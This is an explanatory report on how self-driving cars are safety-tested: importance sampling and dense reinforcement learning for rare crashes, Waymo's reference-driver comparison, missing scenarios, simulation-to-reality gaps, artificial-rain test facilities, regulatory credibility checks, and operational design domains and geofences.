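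Suppose the tester in the example samples dangerous behaviour so heavily that one run in 100 ends in a crash, and that all crashes carry the same weight. That weight has to be 0.0001, because 0.01 × 0.0001 is one in a million. The relative standard error is now √(0.99/(0.01n)), which falls to 10 per cent at n = 9,900. She sees about 99 crashes, almost as many as before, but the computing takes under three hours instead of three years.

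This result depends heavily on the condition that the weights are equal. Suppose half of the real risk comes from cut-ins, which the tester samples heavily, and half from a kind of crash she hasn't thought to make more common. This second kind still occurs in the simulator at its natural rate of one in two million, with a weight of 1, so there is only about a 0.5 per cent chance that it appears at all in 9,900 runs. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions of the test, but a single test will nearly always give half the true risk, with a small standard error and no warning. If the second kind of crash does appear once, the estimate jumps to about 100 times the true value.

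Long scenes with many vehicles make unequal weights hard to avoid, because the weight of a whole run is the product of the ratios for every simulated decision. If the test makes each of 100 successive decisions 10 per cent less likely than in real traffic, the run's weight is about 38,000. For this reason, Liu and Feng report, importance sampling becomes severely inefficient in complex scenes, and many earlier methods handled only short segments with a few other road users.

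### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, addressed this problem by using a neural network to select which events to make more common. The simulated cars around the tested one normally follow the model of natural traffic. At a few selected moments, the network makes a particular car more likely to perform a hostile manoeuvre, such as a tight cut-in. Because the simulated cars drive naturally the rest of the time, most of the ratios in the product are 1.

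The curse of rarity also affects the training of such a network, because hardly any moment in a simulated drive has a bearing on a crash. The researchers therefore score each moment by roughly how likely a crash is within a short time, such as a second. They discard the uncritical moments and join up the rest, so that the network uses a drive's outcome to adjust only the decisions that could have affected it. In one experiment the network controlled the eight nearest cars, each with 33 possible actions every tenth of a second, and was trained to cause as many crashes as possible. The editing removed 80.5 per cent of whole drives and 99.3 per cent of all time steps. A network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while one trained by the ordinary method on the full data made no progress.

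Estimating risk requires training the network for a different goal from causing crashes, so Feng and colleagues rewarded it for reducing the variance of the importance-sampling estimate. They found that when the network's own current choices generated its training data, crashes became much more frequent during training, which looked like success, but the finished test underestimated the crash rate. They avoided this by generating the training data with a separate, fixed rule.

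On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed about once in 6 million 400-metre drives with natural traffic and about once in 300 with the hostile traffic. To estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent, plain simulation needed 190 million drives and the new method about 91,000 on average, roughly 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was similar at a busy German roundabout (about 2,400 times) and smaller on 25-kilometre drives (about 940 times). The network also worked on a second driving model without retraining. The researchers also ran 234 million plain drives, which let them check that the weighted results matched the plain ones for crash types, impact speeds and near misses.

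The researchers then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running the open-source driving software Autoware, on a highway track and an urban track in Michigan. In this vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the car drove on a real road among virtual traffic, so it could crash without damage. The estimates reached the same precision after about 156 runs on the highway track and 117 on the urban one, about 100,000 times fewer than plain testing would need. That comparison must have been calculated, because nobody could drive the 25 million laps needed to confirm it.

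These figures cover only a limited range of driving conditions. Feng and colleagues refer to a model that divides a driving scenario into six layers, and they mainly varied two of them, the road geometry and the moving vehicles. They say they could add weather and temporary changes to the road, which belong to other layers, if they had enough data on how often such conditions occur.

Later research has extended the approach and tried to make the simulated crashes more realistic. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applied dense reinforcement learning to adaptive test environments. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compared a generator called CrashSim with records of real crashes. In the records, road users brake harder as the collision approaches, and CrashSim reproduces this pattern. Two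 other generators, LD-Scene and Strive, mostly kept the other vehicle accelerating into the tested car. Such collisions may be a fair test of how quickly the car reacts, but they should carry little weight in an estimate of risk if real drivers seldom behave that way.

### Comparison with an attentive human

Instead of estimating a crash rate, a company can compare its software with a good human driver in the same conflict. In the cut-in tests from the earlier grid of 1,000, the tested car started braking half a second after the car in front. With both cars at 90 kilometres an hour and the car in front braking as hard as possible, the tested car needs a gap of 12.5 metres, so it crashes at 12. A human who took one second to respond and braked equally hard would need 25 metres and crash too. At 60 kilometres an hour, the software needs 8.3 metres and the human 16.7, so at 12 metres only the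 human crashes. A tester using this comparison would not fail the software on either run, but would fail it if it took a second and a half to respond and hit a car that the human would have avoided.

Waymo developed this approach, which Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) describe in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*. The approach drew on a 2021 project in which Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where the company was operating. They ran Waymo's driving software in simulations of these crashes, using synthetic sensor data. Their analysis separates the initiator of a conflict, who does something surprising, from the responder, who has to react. For example, a car that runs a red light is the initiator, and the car crossing on green is the responder.

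In 2022, Scanlon and colleagues replaced the responder in reconstructed fatal crashes with Waymo's NIEON model, which represents a human driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. The model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent. This result applies to the idealised human driver, not to Waymo's software, and Kusano and colleagues cite it as evidence that the model sets a demanding standard. No real population drives that well, because everyone looks away from the road at times.

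Fatal crashes are a biased sample, however. They contain the conflicts that human drivers failed to resolve, often because somebody was drunk, speeding or distracted. Conflicts that people nearly always resolve, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, rarely appear among them, even though they might be hard for software. Success in reconstructed crashes therefore shows that the software avoids human mistakes, but reveals little about mistakes that only software makes.

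### How Waymo's reference model works

NIEON has a response time and an avoidance manoeuvre. Waymo fitted the response time to recordings of real drivers who were watching the road when a conflict began. It rises in a straight line with the time the surprising event takes to unfold:

response time = a + b × (duration of the surprising event)

If *a* is 0.6 seconds and *b* is 0.5, both invented values, the model responds after 0.8 seconds to a child who steps out within 0.4 seconds, and after 1.6 seconds to a van that drifts across over 2 seconds. Waymo makes the standard stricter by lowering *a*, and uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. At 30 miles an hour, lowering *a* by 0.2 seconds makes the model start braking about 2.7 metres sooner.

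To choose the reference driver's manoeuvre, Waymo simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best outcome. This makes the standard even tougher, because a human has to choose without knowing how each option will end. Some parts of the model need expert judgement in certain scenarios.

In *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, Myers and Saigol (2020), who were designing tests for British regulators, raised two objections to reference driver models. Such a model is itself driving software that somebody has to build and verify. And if a car must match the model in every scenario, developers may have to copy its decisions. Myers and Saigol preferred fixed rules for clear matters, such as never causing a collision when others behave reasonably. For other matters, they proposed a limit on how often harm may occur.

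Waymo's method partly answers the objection about copying, because the software needs to match NIEON only across groups of scenarios rather than in each one. Waymo sorted its scenarios into 35 safety groups by type of conflict and road user, and also into two broad groups, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. In each group the software must have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than NIEON. An event counts as serious when the estimated probability of a serious injury reaches 5 per cent between vehicles, 1.5 per cent for a child on foot, or 10 per cent for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

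Grouping scenarios stops a company from offsetting poor performance around cyclists with good performance at junctions, but it can still hide individual failures. If the model crashes in 20 of a group's scenarios and the software crashes in 15, the software passes, even if an attentive human would have avoided five of those 15 crashes.

### What the 2022 tests found

The published example covers Waymo's move from suburban Chandler to San Francisco and central Phoenix, on streets with speed limits of up to 30 miles an hour. Engineers kept the Chandler scenarios that still applied and searched recorded drives for new ones. Groups of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in Chandler, and fast scooters and skateboards close to the car were 17 times as common in the two new areas. The engineers added scenarios such as a pedestrian breaking out of a crowd, a scooter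 swerving out of a crossing and a person jumping from the back of a double-parked lorry. They acted out many of these on a test track to record real sensor data, then changed speeds or positions in the simulator to leave less room to avoid a collision.

The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48 per cent of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist. Kusano and colleagues report that the software met the standard in all groups, for both collisions and serious injuries. They don't give the number of collisions on either side, so an outsider can't tell how narrowly it passed.

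Waymo's new software had more simulated collisions than the previous release in one group of scenarios, where pedestrians cross in front of the car. The older software had braked lightly and passed close by, while the new software braked earlier and harder. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and went ahead with the release, since the software still met the standard. That decision may well have been right, but the case shows that a change that looks safer can raise the collision count, and that a person still has to interpret the result.

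The tests deliberately cover only conflicts that somebody else starts, and they exclude sensor failures. They also contain few scenarios that the reference driver would find easy, because their purpose is to tell good responses from poor ones. But software could make an error that an attentive human would not, even in an easy scenario such as a closed lane. Waymo relied on other methods for such scenarios, including what Waymo (2020) calls simulated deployments. These run the software through large volumes of recorded driving, most of it uneventful, and measure its overall performance.

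Both projects dealt with driving on surface streets, before Waymo's service expanded to freeways and winter weather. By 2022 the company was creating more of its new scenarios with simulated sensor data, and its later tools, the Critic and the world model, continue that trend. Its driverless fleet has now driven far enough to produce crash records that outsiders can use to check the forecasts.

### When the frequencies are wrong

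Kusano and colleagues say that comparing a self-driving vehicle with human drivers in a set of scenarios does not give a crash rate, because nobody has assigned a frequency to each scenario. To get a rate, an engineer has to multiply how often each scenario occurs by the chance that it ends in a crash, then add up the results.

In an invented example, a catalogue lists three kinds of encounter. Per million miles, the car meets 10,000 cut-ins, 100 pedestrians who step out suddenly and one lane closed with loose cones. Simulation gives crash probabilities of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 respectively, so each kind contributes 0.1 crashes, for a total of 0.3 per million miles. If road crews in a new city close lanes ten times as often, the true total is 1.2, four times the estimate, even though every simulation was accurate. If the catalogue omits closed lanes, the estimate falls to 0.2.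 Running more simulations would make the estimate more precise but would not correct either error.

The rate-based test that Myers and Saigol proposed depends on frequencies in the same way. A regulator would set a maximum rate for each level of harm, then estimate how often a typical vehicle meets each kind of scenario and how likely each variation is. Halving the estimated frequency of a scenario halves its calculated risk and could change the result from a fail to a pass.

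A few thousand miles of recordings are enough to measure how often drivers cut in. It is much harder to measure how often a driver cuts in at 3 metres and then brakes as hard as possible, because that is also a rare event. The engineer usually has to extrapolate from milder cases, and with importance sampling, any error in that extrapolation carries over into the estimated crash risk. If the traffic model makes a manoeuvre ten times too rare, every crash that follows from it gets a tenth of its proper weight.

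Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that their method gives, on average, the same answer as the simulated natural traffic would. They also argue that results in this traffic can represent safety on the road, because they built it from recordings of real driving. Their statistical proof covers only the first claim. Human behaviour may also change once driverless cars are common, for example if people learn that the cars always yield. Waymo's tests assume that people will keep starting the same sorts of conflict as they do now.

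### What the catalogue leaves out

Engineers can look for missing scenarios by comparing the catalogue with events from another source. For San Francisco and Phoenix, Waymo compared its catalogue with 419 collisions that had occurred only in simulation, when engineers replayed what would have followed a safety driver's takeover. The Waymo car was the responder in all of them. The catalogue had no counterpart for 106 of the collisions (25 per cent), 46 of which involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways. The engineers then added scenarios to fill the gaps.

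One event in four is a large share to be missing from a catalogue built from crash databases, recorded traffic and a systematic list of manoeuvres. The figure is the most useful of its kind in this work because it measures what was omitted instead of assuming that nothing was. The share of the risk that the catalogue missed could be more or less than a quarter, since the missing events may have been more or less severe than the rest. The figure also applies only to the catalogue before the additions. Kusano and colleagues say that the process converges on a representative set, but establishing this would take a falling share of missing events over several new batches instead of a result from one.

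The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. In the earlier long-tail example, which has 10,000 kinds of odd situation, a fleet would have met about 10,000 odd situations after 10 million miles, and about 3,700 kinds would have appeared exactly once. The method therefore gives a 37 per cent chance that the next odd situation will be of a new kind. This is correct in the example, and the engineers could calculate it without knowing how many kinds there were.

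To apply this estimate to real driving, someone has to decide which events count as the same kind. The estimate stays near 100 per cent if every parked van in a different position is a new kind, but soon falls to almost nothing if "pedestrian in road" is a single kind. It also applies only to the type of driving that produced the events, so takeovers on surface streets can't be used to estimate what is missing from a catalogue of freeway events. Finally, it measures how often new situations occur but not how dangerous they are, so a catalogue that covers 99 per cent of events could still omit a fatal one.

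Another option is an adaptive search, which uses the software's weak points to choose the next scenario and can find failures that nobody had imagined. Waymo preferred a fixed set of scenarios for its collision tests, partly because engineers can't easily compare two releases that have faced different scenarios, and it left the search for unknown failures to other methods. Researchers have since built tools for finding unknown unsafe events, including TeraSim, a generative simulator cited in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). These searches can combine only what their simulators can represent, so a simulator without standing water will never produce a flooded road.

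## How well do simulated results match the road?

Even a complete catalogue of scenarios with correct frequencies gives a wrong answer if the simulator gets the outcomes wrong. Lambertenghi and colleagues call it false confidence when a car passes a simulated test that it would fail on the road, and a false alarm when the simulation shows a failure that would not happen on the road. False confidence can put a faulty car on the road, while false alarms lead engineers to waste time searching the driving software for a fault that is in the simulator.

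### How a fifth of a second changes the result

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour) when a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. The car keeps its speed for a short delay while its sensors, computer and brakes respond, then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The distance it needs is

distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay and a the braking rate. Braking alone takes 16.1 metres. If the simulator assumes a delay of 0.5 seconds, the car covers another 7.5 metres first and stops about 1.4 metres short of the pedestrian. If the real car's delay is 0.7 seconds, it covers 10.5 metres before it slows and hits the pedestrian at about 4.7 metres per second (17 kilometres an hour). The simulator had the road, the pedestrian and the brakes right, but still gave false confidence. With the two delays swapped, it would have given a false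 alarm.

The extra 0.2 seconds adds 3 metres to the stopping distance, so the two results disagree only if the pedestrian is between 23.6 and 26.6 metres ahead. The car hits a closer pedestrian in both cases and stops in time for one further away. A tester who spreads her tests evenly over distances from 5 to 65 metres will get the wrong result in 5 per cent of them. If she concentrates on distances from 22 to 28 metres, as an efficient search for the boundary would, half of her results will be wrong.

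Errors can also cancel. If the real car has the longer delay but brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops 0.4 metres short of the pedestrian, and the simulator correctly predicts a stop even though its delay and braking figures are both wrong. The errors don't cancel in the same way at other speeds. At 10 metres per second, with the pedestrian 13 metres ahead, the simulated car stops 0.9 metres short and the real one hits the pedestrian at 2 metres per second.

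### Where the differences arise

Lambertenghi's team divides a test set-up into six components, any of which can be simulated or real. An error in any of them could change the result of the braking test.

| Component | What it covers | An error that would matter here |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Road, weather and light | The simulated road is dry and the real one is damp |
| Road users | How others move and react | The simulated pedestrian steps back, but a real one keeps walking |
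| Perception | Sensing, and the data the software receives | The real camera picks out the pedestrian later, against a dark hedge |
| Localisation | The car's estimate of its own position and motion | The simulator supplies the exact speed, but the real estimate is too low |
| Actuation | Steering, brakes and tyres | Real brakes take time to build up pressure |
| Computing platform | The computer and the software running on it | The car's own computer is slower than the one in the laboratory |

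Improving one component does not fix the others. A company could spend a year making its simulated images more lifelike, but the braking test would still be wrong because of the computer's delay.

### What researchers have measured

Lambertenghi and colleagues started with 4,195 publications from 2018 onwards and selected the 235 that measured or tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality in a way relevant to testing. About 76 per cent offer a way to reduce the gap, while 56 studies only measure it. Perception is the most common topic, with 84 studies, and 21 focus on actuation. None focuses mainly on localisation, although seven study it in some form.

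Nearly all the studies (94 per cent) report some kind of check, but most check only one of the steps by which a simulation error can alter a test result. For example, a simulated image may differ from a real one, which may change how the car drives and turn a pass into a fail. The mapping sorts the relevant metrics into four families: 107 studies compare sensor data or perception, 96 the driving system's behaviour, 37 the vehicle's dynamics and 34 safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies use metrics from two or more families, nine from at least three and three from all four. Even those 61 may not show how a difference affects the test result, since a study can measure both images and collisions without connecting them. Only eight report a pass/fail rate or how often a person had to take over. The mapping leaves out industrial reports, so companies may know more than it suggests.

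An overall agreement rate can hide the errors that matter most. In an invented example, engineers run 1,000 tests both in simulation and with a real car:

| | Real car passes | Real car fails |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 940 | 5 |
| Fails in simulation | 15 | 40 |

The simulator and the real car agree in 98 per cent of tests. But the real car failed 45 tests, and the simulator missed five of those failures (11 per cent). Of the 55 failures the simulator reported, 15 (27 per cent) were false alarms. A simulator that reported a pass in every test would still agree with the real car 95.5 per cent of the time, so the mapping calls for benchmarks that publish all four numbers and separate routine scenes from those near the boundary between passing and failing.

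### When test methods disagree

Some studies in the mapping find that software fails on different inputs in offline tests, such as log replay, than in closed-loop tests. A small, steady error can cause this difference. If the software keeps the car pointing one degree off course at 15 metres per second, the car drifts 26 centimetres sideways each second and is 1.3 metres off after five seconds. An offline test that allows two degrees of error would still pass every image. Conversely, a ten-degree error in a single image would fail the offline test, but in closed loop the car might correct it a tenth of a second later.

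Other researchers have found that two simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system, and that both can differ from reality. Failures found in simulation may transfer only partly to a physical vehicle. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella compared a small-scale physical car with its digital twin, a virtual copy. Small cars make crashes cheap to study, but their brakes, tyres and sensors differ from a full-size car's, so Lambertenghi and colleagues warn against assuming that results carry over.

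Some simulators give different results when engineers repeat the same test. If a scene ends in a crash in one run out of five, a single run has an 80 per cent chance of missing the crash, and ten runs have only an 11 per cent chance of all missing it. Repeating the test helps with this variation, but it does not correct an error that is present in every run, such as a delay of 0.5 seconds that should be 0.7.

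Some researchers therefore combine simulators. The digital siblings method pools the predictions of several simulators, and MultiSim searches for failures across them. If two simulators each independently miss one real failure in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if they share a tyre model that makes them miss the same failures, the second catches none of the failures the first missed. So agreement between simulators is evidence about the road only to the extent that they were built differently, and even then it has to be checked against a physical test.

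### Driving the same scene twice

The most direct check is to run one scene in both worlds with the same software and compare what the car does. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, describes how Waabi, the self-driving truck developer that she founded and runs, does this. Engineers record a real drive and build a digital twin of the scene, including its traffic, weather and light. They use the twin to start the simulation, then let the software drive in closed loop, typically for tens of seconds, while the simulated traffic reacts. This produces two trajectories, one real and one simulated, and a score:

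realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi reports a score of 99.7 per cent for its simulator, Waabi World. The score measures whether the tested vehicle drives the same way in simulation as on the road. The realism score in Waymo's public challenge instead measures how closely simulated road users resemble recorded ones.

Urtasun makes a good case for comparing matched scenes instead of overall statistics. A truck might brake hard equally often in simulation and on the road, but for different reasons. In simulation it might wrongly detect pedestrians in crowds, while on the road it might mistake scraps of tyre for pedestrians. The totals would match even though the simulator had reproduced none of the real errors.

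The 99.7 per cent figure is much weaker evidence than she suggests when she calls it irrefutable. It is the company's own figure, published without the number of tests or how often the simulated and real runs had the same pass or fail result. The five example scenes, which score between 99.0 and 99.8 per cent, are all lane changes and merges, with no emergency stops. The published formula also doesn't define what the distance is relative to. If it is the distance travelled, the braking example would get an excellent score even though the car hits the pedestrian in only one of the two runs. Suppose the car drives 300 metres before the pedestrian appears. Up to the moment of impact, the simulated and real cars are never more than about 2.2 metres apart, and for most of the run they are in the same place, so the score would be above 99.9 per cent.

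Paired tests would be most informative for near-crashes, but nobody can stage those safely on a public road. A test track solves part of the problem because engineers can use a dummy pedestrian and repeat the run. They need several repetitions because a real car's behavior also varies between runs. If its delay is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.55 and 0.75 seconds, the car will stop in time in a little over a fifth of runs, so one successful stop could match the simulator's result by chance.

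Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes a form of vehicle-in-the-loop testing in which a version of the simulator runs on the vehicle's computer while the vehicle drives on a test track. The simulator adds simulated road users to the real sensor readings within milliseconds. The brakes, tyres and onboard computer are real, so this kind of test would expose an unexpected delay in braking. But because the other road users are simulated, it provides little evidence about whether a real driver would have left room.

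### Correcting for a known error

Paired tests can also make an imperfect simulator useful. The mapping cites Sim2Val, a method that relies on a standard statistical technique called control variates. In simplified form,

estimate = R − β × (S_paired − S_all)

R is the average result of the real drives, S_paired is the average simulated result for the same scenes, and S_all is the average over a much larger set of simulated scenes. β measures how strongly the real results follow the simulated ones. Suppose that in 100 paired scenes the car kept an average gap of 2.0 metres on the road and 2.6 in simulation, while in 10,000 simulated scenes it kept 2.4. The paired scenes were therefore slightly easier than usual, so with a β of 1 the estimate for the road is 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 metres.

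The simulator was wrong by 0.6 metres in the paired scenes, but the method uses only the difference between two simulated averages, so a constant error cancels out. If real and simulated results have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the estimate falls to about 19 per cent of its former value (1 − 0.9²). The 100 real drives then give about as precise an estimate as 500 would without simulation. However, the paired scenes have to be a fair sample of the larger set. A hundred quiet drives can't correct the results of 10,000 simulated near-crashes, because the simulator's error may be different in near-crashes.

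### When the physical test is also a simulation

Comparing simulated results with a physical test assumes that the physical test is realistic. Testers can't schedule rain, for example, so several test centres spray water over real sensors instead. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how closely this artificial rain resembles natural rain.

The cited measurements from two European facilities show that actual rainfall differed from the settings. At CARISSMA in Germany, settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres an hour produced average rainfall of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 millimetres an hour. At PAVIN in France, a setting of 17 produced about 19, while settings of 50, 101 and 175 produced about 39, 83 and 139. An engineer who compared a simulated downpour of 50 millimetres an hour with a CARISSMA test at the same setting would be comparing it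 with rainfall of about 31 millimetres an hour, and might blame the simulator for the difference.

The size and speed of raindrops also matter, not just the rain's intensity, because they affect how the drops scatter a lidar's light. In one earlier experiment that Xia and colleagues discuss, the lidar detected fewer points on its target as the artificial rain got heavier, but recovered some of them at the highest setting, 120 millimetres an hour. The original researchers attributed the recovery to changes in the nozzles, which altered the drops and where they fell. Without that explanation, a tester might have concluded that the lidar works better in extremely heavy rain than in less intense rain.

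Xia and colleagues measured the drops at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and compared them with about 10,000 samples of real rain. They then worked out the equivalent real rainfall for each path through the area and checked this against lidar data recorded in real rain. The two paths they recommend corresponded to 11.5 and 8.3 millimetres an hour, so the rain was nearly 40 per cent heavier on one than on the other, although both ran through the same small area. Reporting the rain along the path, as they propose, would at least let a tester simulate the conditions the sensor met.

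### Scenes with no real counterpart

A paired test requires a real drive to compare with the simulated one, and none exists for a generated scene such as Waymo's tornado.

In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), two specialists object to relying on AI-simulated scenes. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this "AI talking to AI" and asks where the ground truth is. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former NHTSA adviser, objects particularly to using simulated data both to build world models and to validate them. She expects the practice to cause deaths in safety-critical systems, and says developers aren't testing enough to know whether the models are good enough.

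Waymo responded that, over 127 million miles with no human driver, its cars had a tenth as many crashes causing serious injury or worse as human drivers would have had. That record reflects Waymo's whole approach, including its road testing and maps, so it provides little evidence of whether one simulator is accurate in a tornado. Waymo also said that internal benchmarks show its world model has "the highest level of realism to date", but gave no figures. Waabi cited its 99.7 per cent figure, and Axios noted that other companies don't share similar measurements. Urtasun told Axios that developers should have to prove a simulator's realism before regulators rely on simulated driving tests.

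Her paired method can test a world model, as long as the scene starts from a recorded drive. It is unclear how far a good score on recorded drives extends to invented ones. For scenes with no real counterpart, Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest testing whether the model stays consistent over time, whether its different sensors agree and whether other road users react sensibly. These checks would catch an elephant that appears in the camera images but not in the lidar data. They wouldn't reveal whether an elephant that appears in both moves like a real one.

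Much of the published research on generated scenes measures appearance. In the mapping, 41 studies use generative methods to make simulated inputs more realistic, and 18 studies of all kinds use a family of scores that compare the statistics of generated and real images or video. A more relevant test for an invented scene would be to stage part of it, for example by driving the car past a life-size model of the animal on a track, and check whether the car detects the model at the same distance as it detected the animal in the simulator.

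### How regulators assess a simulator

In Europe, authorities have to approve an automated vehicle before a manufacturer can sell it, and they accept simulation as part of the evidence. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, identify the two main sets of rules. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that can ask a driver to take over, and EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers systems that don't need one. The EU regulation includes a procedure for assessing the credibility of a simulation toolchain, meaning the simulator together with the models and software connected to it. The UN's guidelines for validating automated driving, known as NATM, set out much the same process:

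1. The manufacturer describes the toolchain, what it will use the results for, its assumptions and known limits, and how serious the consequences would be if it were wrong.
2. It documents how it manages the toolchain, including the versions, the experience of the staff and the origin of the data.
3. It verifies the software by checking the code and the calculations, and by finding out which inputs affect the results most. In the braking example, each tenth of a second of delay moves the stopping point by 1.5 metres, so the delay would deserve careful measurement.
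4. It validates the toolchain by choosing a measure, setting the accuracy it requires and comparing simulated results with physical tests. It also has to estimate the remaining uncertainty.
5. The authority or its assessor reviews the documentation, and can run physical tests to check it.

A toolchain that meets these requirements is credible for a particular use. The NATM guidelines also call for manufacturers to justify any extrapolation beyond the scenes in which they compared simulated and physical results. For a generated tornado, this would be the hardest requirement to meet. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, similarly combines checks on a manufacturer's models with physical tests. But its protocol allows idealised perception, so a good result doesn't show that the car's cameras would have detected the pedestrian.

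The procedure does not specify how accurate a simulation must be. Lambertenghi and colleagues say that researchers still have to turn these aims into measurable limits for specific claims. They suggest that a verdict can remain unresolved when a plausible error could reverse it. By that reasoning, if physical tests show that the simulated stopping point is accurate to within a metre, a stop 1.4 metres short of the pedestrian counts as a pass. A stop 0.6 metres short is unresolved and should be tested on the track.

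Comparisons between simulation and the road can also go out of date, because a new camera, retrained perception software or a simulator update may change which errors matter. The manufacturer then has to work out which comparisons still hold and repeat the rest. If new software makes the car brake a tenth of a second later, the simulated stop that left 1.4 metres to spare becomes a collision by a few centimetres, and an old error in the simulated brakes may now determine whether the car hits or stops in time.

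## What does a geofence restrict, and what happens when conditions change inside it?

Simulated and physical tests cover only the conditions people chose to test, so a company also has to keep the car within those conditions once it carries passengers. A geofence keeps the car on tested streets and junctions, but ice, crowds and power cuts can still occur there after the car has set off.

### What an approved ODD contains

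The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, approves an operational design domain (ODD) for each company. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* sets out the ODD that the DMV approved in November 2025 for the company's public service. This ODD applies to the Jaguar I-PACE and a newer vehicle, the Ojai.

| Element | Included | Excluded |
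|---|---|---|
| Area | Shaded zones on maps of Northern and Southern California | The rest of the state |
| Roads | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways | No type that a ride or delivery would need |
| Speed | All speed limits | Nothing |
| Weather | All rain, fog and other conditions | Driverless operation with widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Hours | Day and night | Nothing |

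Apart from the map, the only exclusion is "widespread" snow and ice, and Waymo gives no threshold for "widespread". A single icy bridge would seem to be inside the ODD. So would a flooded underpass, a dead traffic light or a crowd in the road, since none of these is excluded. A car that meets one of them is still in conditions it was supposedly designed for, so the company can't explain a failure there by saying the car was outside its limits.

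The cars may drive under tighter limits than these. Waymo reserves the right to restrict some or all of its cars at certain times of day, around certain road features or in certain weather. It calls these limits dynamic operating parameters and can change them without redrawing the ODD. The public statement therefore gives the outer limits on what the cars may do, but not the limits in force in a given week. The DMV can also tighten the limits, as it did when it barred freeway driving in November 2026.

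### The area a regulator permits and the area a company serves

The DMV's November 2025 approval changed only the area where Waymo was permitted to operate. Waymo had previously been limited to the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north, and mainly to the city of Los Angeles in the south. The new area covered the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo gave no timetable for most of the expansion. Two months later, Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) still described a service on the Peninsula and in greater Los Angeles. Waymo carried its first public passengers in San Diego, the next city to open, more than nine months after the approval.

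Part of this delay was regulatory, because the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which oversees passenger services, had to approve an updated safety plan. Waymo also says that it completes a thorough validation before driving without a human in any new area, even though it finds its technology "highly transferable". A large permitted area is therefore weak evidence that the company has finished checking all of it. The permitted area also does little to limit distribution shift, which is limited mostly by the smaller area where Waymo offers service.

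A freight company's geofence can be a set of routes rather than an area. Aurora, whose driverless trucks began running between Dallas and Houston in 2025, keeps to set routes between terminals. Its engineers can inspect every ramp and bridge on a route more thoroughly than anyone could inspect every street in a city, but a closure halfway along leaves a truck with few alternatives. California now allows heavy driverless trucks but keeps them off local roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, unless the road lies on a direct route between places such as depots, shippers' premises and charging stations. The DMV first wanted companies to list every route and local road. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it dropped the idea after companies objected that such lists would be a burden to maintain.

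Tesla opened its robotaxi service in part of Austin in June 2025 and has since enlarged the area. It relies much less than Waymo on detailed maps made in advance, so the boundary of its service area is where Tesla has chosen to stop offering rides, which may not be where a map ends. Two companies can therefore do quite different amounts of local preparation for service areas of the same size.

### How a boundary reaches the car

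Companies publish little about the software that enforces a geofence, but it usually relies on a map stored as a network of short road segments, each with an expected travel time. The route planner picks the path with the lowest total time. To enforce the boundary, engineers leave out every segment beyond it, so no route can include one. If the quickest trip would take 12 minutes but use a street outside the boundary, the planner chooses a 17-minute trip that stays inside. If the destination is outside, the app declines the ride or offers a drop-off nearby.

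Temporary exclusions work in much the same way, except that staff at an operations centre send them to cars already on the road. When a street closes for a parade, staff mark its segments as closed and each car plans a new route. If the planner deletes the closed segments, a car already on the street has no permitted way to leave. One solution is to keep those segments but give them a very large penalty, so that a car outside never enters and a car inside takes the shortest way out.

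Location is easy to check from moment to moment, because localisation software calculates the car's position to within centimetres. Conditions are harder to check, because the car has to infer them from sensors that cover only its own surroundings. It may detect snow on one street but can't determine whether the snow is widespread, so the decision to suspend driving throughout a city has to draw on weather reports or data from many cars.

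Rain and fog seldom take a Waymo car out of its ODD, and the software responds by slowing down. When a car can't detect obstacles as far ahead, it has to drive more slowly to be able to stop in time. For example, a car that needs half a second to react and can brake at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road can travel at up to 16 metres per second (58 kilometres an hour) and still stop for a stationary vehicle it detects 40 metres away. If fog halves that distance, the car's safe speed falls to about 10.8 metres per second (39 kilometres an hour). Waymo confirms only that its cars tend to drive more slowly as fog or rain gets heavier, and doesn't publish a rule.

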